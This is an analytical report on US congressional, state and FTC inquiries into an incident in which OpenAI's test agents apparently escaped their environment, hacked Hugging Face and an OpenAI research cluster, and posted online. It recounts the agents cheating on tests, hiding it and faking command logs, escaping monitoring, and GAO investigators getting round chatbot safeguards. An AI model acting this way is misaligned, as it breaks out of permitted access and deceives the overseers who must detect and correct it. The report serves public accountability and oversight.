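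Even very independent reviewers can only judge what they get to see, and OpenAI left out two periods. In May, the agents first found ways to communicate and get online, and an OpenAI team saw some of this without raising the alarm effectively. From 13 to 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of one of its research clusters. These periods are probably the most relevant to whether OpenAI was negligent, because they show how long it failed to notice and how far the agents could get inside the company. OpenAI has published its own account of both periods, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its findings, but the METR and Redwood team did not investigate either period in depth.

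In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the review. But METR itself thanked OpenAI for the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and said that this set "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents.

These views are compatible. OpenAI gave outsiders much more access than AI companies usually do, but it also kept more control than it should have over an investigation into its own failure. One critic blamed the company, not the reviewers, for the restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, with the freedom to publish what they find. That seems like a better standard, but it would probably take a law, because a company that can choose its investigators can also decline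 to invite them next time.

### The dispute over the logs

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, asked for the raw records before Casar did. Days after OpenAI's first disclosure, he called for a detailed transcript, wanting to know, among other things, whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said the company should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes both.

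Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have explained publicly why it withheld the logs. Casar quotes no reason from their replies, and he probably would have criticized any reason they had given. The dispute is hard to judge because only one side has argued its case. If the companies have good reasons, they could state them without revealing anything sensitive.

The logs would be especially useful for testing the companies' claims about their safeguards. Anthropic says the protections on its public models would have prevented all three of its incidents, and OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack more than a day in advance. Both claims are hypothetical, and both companies have a strong interest in them being true. Casar pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic can check its claim without the logs. Researchers could check OpenAI's claim by running their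 own monitor over the transcripts to see when it first raised an alert. OpenAI has published some excerpts from the agents' reasoning and messages, but a company choosing excerpts can easily pick ones that its monitor would have caught.

Hugging Face set some precedent for releasing more when it published a 23-page report on 29 July, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's later report, with lines of code and evidence from the company's own systems. OpenAI's report had neither, and it left out the prompt that started the agents.

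The members opened by asking OpenAI to release the logs publicly, but question 12 asked it to provide the models' reasoning "or characterize in detail" what it showed. OpenAI provided much of that description in its own documents and through the reviewers, so it arguably complied with part of question 12 while refusing the main demand to release the logs. It more clearly omitted the prompt, which the members had asked for in detail without offering an alternative.

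As a compromise, OpenAI could in principle have shown the full logs to more outside researchers, and for longer, or given them to congressional staff in confidence. Casar proposed neither in his letters and asked for the most complete form of disclosure. Without a committee behind him, he had little power to insist on it and no formal process for receiving confidential records.

### After the second deadline

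Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer the remaining questions and told them to release their future findings. Neither is publicly known to have replied again. They may have answered privately, but Casar had published everything up to that point and would have had little reason to stop.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also wrote separate letters to Altman on 9 September. Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" (Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026)).

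New evidence kept emerging that made Casar's unanswered questions look more important. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the posts since June. If so, it knew two months before Casar asked how often its models had got online without permission.

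On 27 September, the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that AI agents from leading labs had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. It is unclear how many of these events OpenAI knew about when it replied to Casar on 31 August.

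## August to December 2026: committee inquiries and what they obtained

Greg Casar could point out what OpenAI had left out of its reply, but he had no committee through which to demand the rest. Some of the other legislators who wrote to the company about the Hugging Face incident held committee posts that gave them that power, and Senator Josh Hawley used his to open a formal investigation.

### A request for a briefing

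Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and Democratic ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, sent the first and mildest of these letters on 31 July and announced it on 3 August. They asked Sam Altman for a briefing and worried that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

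They also raised the problem that guardrails meant to prevent misuse of a model can hinder defenders. If a hospital's security team pasted malicious code into a chatbot and asked what the code did, the chatbot might refuse, just as it would refuse the attacker.

Ogles and Ramirez asked OpenAI for a briefing "as soon as possible", according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, but set no deadline. They asked no numbered questions and requested no documents. A briefing is a reasonable way to start, since staff can ask follow-up questions on the spot and a company may speak more freely in private. However, the public might never learn what OpenAI said.

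It is not publicly known whether the briefing took place. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had delayed conversations with House members about the incident. Those conversations could include this briefing, though the magazine didn't say so, and OpenAI may have given it privately later. Ten days after signing the briefing request, Ramirez helped lead the letter asking Speaker Johnson for public hearings with AI executives under oath.

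### Hawley's investigation

Hawley's letter to Altman is dated Wednesday, 9 September, but press reports differ on the day. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) places it on the Tuesday, and Scripps News places it on the Thursday. Hawley asked 16 questions and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer them and hand over documents, according to Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the inquiry.

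Hawley wrote as chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on disaster management. He had used the crime subcommittee for his 2025 inquiry into chatbots and children. The choice matters because a committee can issue subpoenas only on subjects within its jurisdiction, and software tests are not obviously part of disaster management. Hawley connected the two by asking what would happen to "critical infrastructure, banks, and utilities" if AI agents hacked into them.

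In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The subcommittee also covers the census, so after that disclosure it would have been hard for OpenAI's lawyers to argue that its agents were outside the subcommittee's jurisdiction.

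According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, Hawley used the six-page letter to ask OpenAI to describe the test environment, explain how the agents got out, identify every model involved and provide a complete timeline with timestamps. He also asked why OpenAI had continued the tests after earlier signs of trouble, why outside reviewers had received limited access, and what had happened in a second wave of attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

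OpenAI had already published a fair amount on the first few subjects, so the document requests were more likely to produce something new. Hawley asked for internal communications, incident records, application and moderation logs, source code, policies and training materials. He also asked for the agreements governing the work of METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that had reviewed the incident.

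Those agreements could settle the dispute over whether OpenAI had dictated the terms of the review. Any drafts that OpenAI and the reviewers exchanged, for example, might show whether the reviewers had asked to study all of May and June and been refused, or had chosen to concentrate on one week because they had only six days on site.

Hawley's request for logs was sensible, but the logs would be less conclusive than they seem. The agents had looked for ways to make it appear that they had run different commands from the ones they ran. METR found that they had succeeded, on a small scale, in parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Anyone reading the logs would have to compare them with records that the agents could not alter. A disaster-management subcommittee would probably need outside experts to do that and to examine the source code.

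Part of Hawley's request was too ambitious. According to Mother Jones, he asked for every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment, a public server or another outside system. OpenAI could list only the incidents it knew about, and it had taken weeks to notice some of the most serious ones. Hawley would have learned more by also asking which records the company had searched, and for which dates.

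### Did OpenAI redact important details?

Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" about the unreleased research model, which he said was involved in 95 percent of the agents' attack activity. He added that the outside reviewers could not "query" the model, meaning they could read what it had written during the incident but not give it new prompts.

The second complaint is probably more important. With access to the model, the reviewers could have rerun the test under different conditions, for instance by telling the model that its score no longer mattered, and seen whether it still attacked. That is much harder to work out from transcripts, which can show what the model did and the reasons it wrote down.

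Hawley's complaint about redaction is fair when applied to the model but weaker when applied to the incident, since the reviewers had reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. A company also has fair reasons not to publish technical details of an unreleased model with unusual hacking skills, because those details would interest competitors and criminals.

Those reasons are much weaker for a Senate subcommittee. OpenAI could have given the redacted details to Hawley's staff in confidence, although Congress is free to publish what it receives. Casar had no formal way to receive such material, so this was one of Hawley's main advantages over him.

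### Was it reckless to continue testing?

Hawley's more serious charge was that OpenAI had known its agents were misbehaving and had "let the evaluations continue anyway", which he called reckless. His letter cited the METR and Redwood review, but MeriTalk points out that the reviewers did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. As The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* noted, the better evidence is in OpenAI's own technical report, where the company acknowledged that an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board.

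In law, being reckless usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway, so whether the word applies depends largely on who knew what. It best fits OpenAI's conduct on 27 June, when staff let the test continue despite a security alert. It fits less well in July, because OpenAI made changes before it resumed testing, and a company that tries to fix a problem and fails is usually careless rather than reckless.

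Even the June decision is hard to judge from outside. An engineer might have seen one agent leave a note for another and thought it harmless. That would be a bad mistake, but different from a manager reading that agents had reached the internet and deciding the test results were worth the risk. The internal messages Hawley requested would show which was closer to the truth.

OpenAI did not publicly respond to either charge. Its spokesperson Nate Evans told Scripps News that the incident was "an important moment for AI safety", and that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and "published a detailed report". OpenAI had done so, but Hawley's complaint was about that report.

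### Letters from Blumenthal and Van Hollen

Senator Richard Blumenthal also wrote to Altman on 9 September. He and Hawley had questioned Meta together in 2023 as chair and ranking member of a subcommittee, but this time they wrote separately, and Blumenthal signed only as a US senator. He asked seven questions and set a deadline of 24 September.

Blumenthal began with an OpenAI employee's remark, reported by TIME, that the incident felt like a big warning shot to outsiders but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". He asked for a list of all such incidents and of every website and channel the agents had used to coordinate. He also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 posts by its agents on public websites, but in another question he cited researchers who thought the company had known about the German site by June and had cut off access to it.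 If they were right, OpenAI did notice, and the better question is why it told nobody.

Blumenthal was the only one of these legislators to focus on OpenAI's next model as well as its past conduct. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors, which matters because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning. Blumenthal asked how OpenAI had assessed two technical changes to Astra, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth". A model with recurrence generally passes its work through the same internal layers several times before it writes anything, so more of its reasoning can happen where nobody can read it.

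METR and Redwood relied heavily on what the agents had written, so investigators might have far less to work with if a future model broke into another company and people could not clearly interpret its writing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, later spoke to senators about this risk. Asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, he replied, "Minus 12 months." He said researchers had seen an OpenAI model produce reasoning the previous year that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand.

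Blumenthal's last question was about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which Jason Kwon had cited in July 2024 to reassure five senators about the company's oversight of safety. Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected or failed to carry out any of its recommendations. This tests the committee's influence much better than asking who sits on it.

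Blumenthal also used the letter to promote the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in 2025, about a year before they asked OpenAI these questions. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to submit information about them to the Department of Energy before deploying them, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, from Blumenthal's office. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. The Hugging Face incident exposes a gap in the bill. If the duty to submit information begins only when a company is about to deploy a model, it might not cover a research model that the company never meant to release.

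Scripps News reported on 10 September that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess the safety and risks of OpenAI's models. This has some advantages over a list of questions, because an agency's specialists can examine technical material that a senator's staff could not. But Van Hollen was relying on OpenAI to agree, as the five senators had in 2024 when they asked about government testing. Evans gave the same statement in response to both Hawley and Van Hollen, and it did not promise access.

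### A hearing without Altman

Hawley held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" on 30 September, the day before his deadline. He said Altman had declined his invitation to testify, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

Altman had, however, said on 29 July that he was meeting some senators to talk about OpenAI's upcoming models, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* (Rozen, 2026). A private meeting suits a chief executive much better than a hearing because there is normally no transcript and he has more control over the subject. The day before Hawley's hearing, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other AI executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. At the hearing, Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" pledge, saying companies could simply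 choose to stop being morally bound.

Without anyone from OpenAI, the senators had to learn about the incident from outsiders. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told them that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents during the evaluation. Roughly 700 of them, or about 7 percent, took part in the attack. Painter also said that hacking Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort, in which the agents cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it.

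This was useful, but Painter could speak only about what METR had been allowed to examine. He could not tell the senators why OpenAI's staff had let the test run on 27 June, or who at the company had known. By holding the hearing before the deadline, Hawley also gave up the chance to question witnesses about any written answers from OpenAI.

The senators spent much of their time on liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told them that existing laws on negligence, faulty products and deceptive business practices might already apply. He said criminal law was harder to use because it usually requires proof of intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. He urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents injure or kill someone or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company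 pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

The choice between these rules affects how much Hawley's investigation matters. Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence to recover its repair costs. It would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, so the records of the June alert would be central. If Congress adopted Hawley's rule, Hugging Face would need to show little more than that OpenAI's agents had caused the damage. Under Ohm's narrower proposal, it would probably still have to prove negligence, since nobody was hurt and an AI platform may not count as critical infrastructure.

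Senators disagreed about whether to slow AI development. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents "go crazy". The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

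### What the deadlines produced

| Request | Signed as | Due | Publicly known result by December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ogles and Ramirez, 31 July | Subcommittee chairman and ranking member | No date set | No confirmation of a briefing |
| Blumenthal, 9 September | Individual senator | 24 September | No reply |
| Hawley, 9 September | Subcommittee chairman | 1 October | A press statement and a hearing without OpenAI |
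| Van Hollen, reported 10 September | Senator | "Immediately" | A press statement |

There were no reports by December that OpenAI had given Hawley documents, or that his subcommittee had issued a subpoena or published findings. The company may have produced material in confidence, as in his chatbot inquiry. It had some reason to cooperate, because the law against false statements probably covered its answers to Hawley and because it was asking Congress for national AI safety rules.

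OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on several US government websites around the time of Blumenthal's deadline, which gave him a small part of the list he wanted. But it said the disclosure came from a broader review of its models' behaviour, and nothing links the announcement to his letter.

Mother Jones had predicted that OpenAI would probably not comply with Hawley's request, citing its late and partial answer to Casar, and called the investigation a "mild concession" to public anger about AI. The magazine was not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the public record through December gives little reason to disagree. Hawley had a plausible claim to jurisdiction, a list of specific documents and a Democratic ranking member, Andy Kim, who had said voluntary measures were not enough, but he does not seem to have sought a subpoena.

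### What stronger tools produced

Altman did not appear before legislators in Washington on 30 September. On 6 October, Kwon, an OpenAI executive, admitted at an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company's response to a breach of a government site was "not good enough".

That single sentence doesn't give the number of such breaches, but it is more candid than anything OpenAI is known to have told Hawley, Blumenthal or Van Hollen. A spokesperson can send the same statement to several senators without much embarrassment, whereas a witness who keeps repeating a prepared line in front of legislators looks evasive. Kwon had also written OpenAI's reassuring letter to the five senators in 2024, so the difference may be due more to the setting than to the person.

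In the United States, state officials moved from letters to legal orders faster than Congress did. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had already opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, served the company with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena also covered other cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

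OpenAI's tone changed a little. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information to Bonta's office. This may have been only politeness, and it doesn't show what OpenAI handed over, but the company did say publicly that it would provide something. Bonta said developers that fail to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable". His threat was more direct than Hawley's because an attorney general can take a company to court, while Hawley could mostly threaten bad publicity and a possible law.

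On 29 September a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it had broken the state's computer-access law. The group sought an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If a judge lets the suit proceed, the group could ask the court to make OpenAI hand over relevant records, an option that individual members of Congress do not have.

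The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also used compulsory powers, and news of its subpoenas emerged in mid-October. The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which gives it an interest in the sort of promise that legislators had been citing since 2024. If a company told customers that it applied certain safeguards and knew that it didn't, the FTC could in principle treat the promise as deception, while a senator could only complain about it.

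These tools are better for punishing a company than for informing the public. An investigator usually keeps subpoenaed material confidential unless the case reaches court, and the company may settle before then. A congressional committee has wide freedom to publish what it receives. The public might therefore have learned more about the June decision from a subpoena by Hawley's subcommittee than it will from Bonta's, although Bonta has more power to act on it.

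### A year-old letter at the Nvidia hearing

On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the company's chip exports. One senator cited a letter from a year earlier as evidence that a warning had been ignored. Legislators could use letters about safety testing in the same way, even letters that got no useful answer.

The letter was useful because it was dated. Companies criticised after something goes wrong often say that nobody could have foreseen the problem, and a dated letter makes that harder to claim. If an AI agent broke into a bank in 2027, for example, a senator could remind OpenAI that Hawley had asked about banks in September 2026. That would prove only that he had raised the danger, and the senator would still have to show that the company could have prevented the break-in. A specific warning would also be much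 more persuasive than a vague one about everything that might go wrong.

### Who holds the power from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship when the new Congress begins in January. He can still ask questions at hearings and write letters, but he will need Democrats' support to take his investigation further.

The most important change for AI companies is probably on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, the parent of Hawley's subcommittee. Maggie Hassan, who wrote to Hugging Face in July about sexual deepfakes, will chair the full committee. Unlike other Senate committee chairs, she will not need the ranking member's consent to issue a subpoena, nor will the chair of the committee's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Blumenthal led that subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats last controlled the Senate,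 and could do so again.

Senator Hassan, a member of the minority, obtained evidence without the companies' cooperation by asking the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each to produce a plan for a terrorist attack in under 12 hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. In at least one test, the model refused at first, but the investigators got around its safeguards. The GAO cautioned that the details were not new and that many were available online, but said AI had done in hours what could have taken weeks.

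In their responses, included in the 61-page report, the developers mostly said that they were still improving their safeguards. If Hassan had only written to ask whether their products could help plan an attack, she would probably have received much the same answer, without the test results. The audit lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, and it worked because anyone can use these products. The same method could not have shown the GAO what happened inside OpenAI's private test environment, but a subpoena would help with that.

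House committee chairs can usually issue subpoenas alone. Ramirez is the senior Democrat on the cybersecurity subcommittee, so she is well placed to take over from Ogles, and Casar sits on the Oversight Committee. Neither will automatically gain the power to subpoena OpenAI, but each will need to persuade a Democratic chair instead of a Republican Speaker.

Subpoenas could be hard to enforce. If an AI executive defied one and the House or Senate referred the case for prosecution, President Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to bring charges, and Trump opposes slowing AI development. A Democratic chair might therefore have to ask a court to order compliance, which takes longer. Most companies would probably negotiate first.

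Hassan said that one of her first hearings as chair would be about AI risks and ways to improve safety. She does not appear to have said whether she will call Altman or pursue Hawley's request for documents. If Altman declines another invitation, she will be able to subpoena him without any Republican's agreement.
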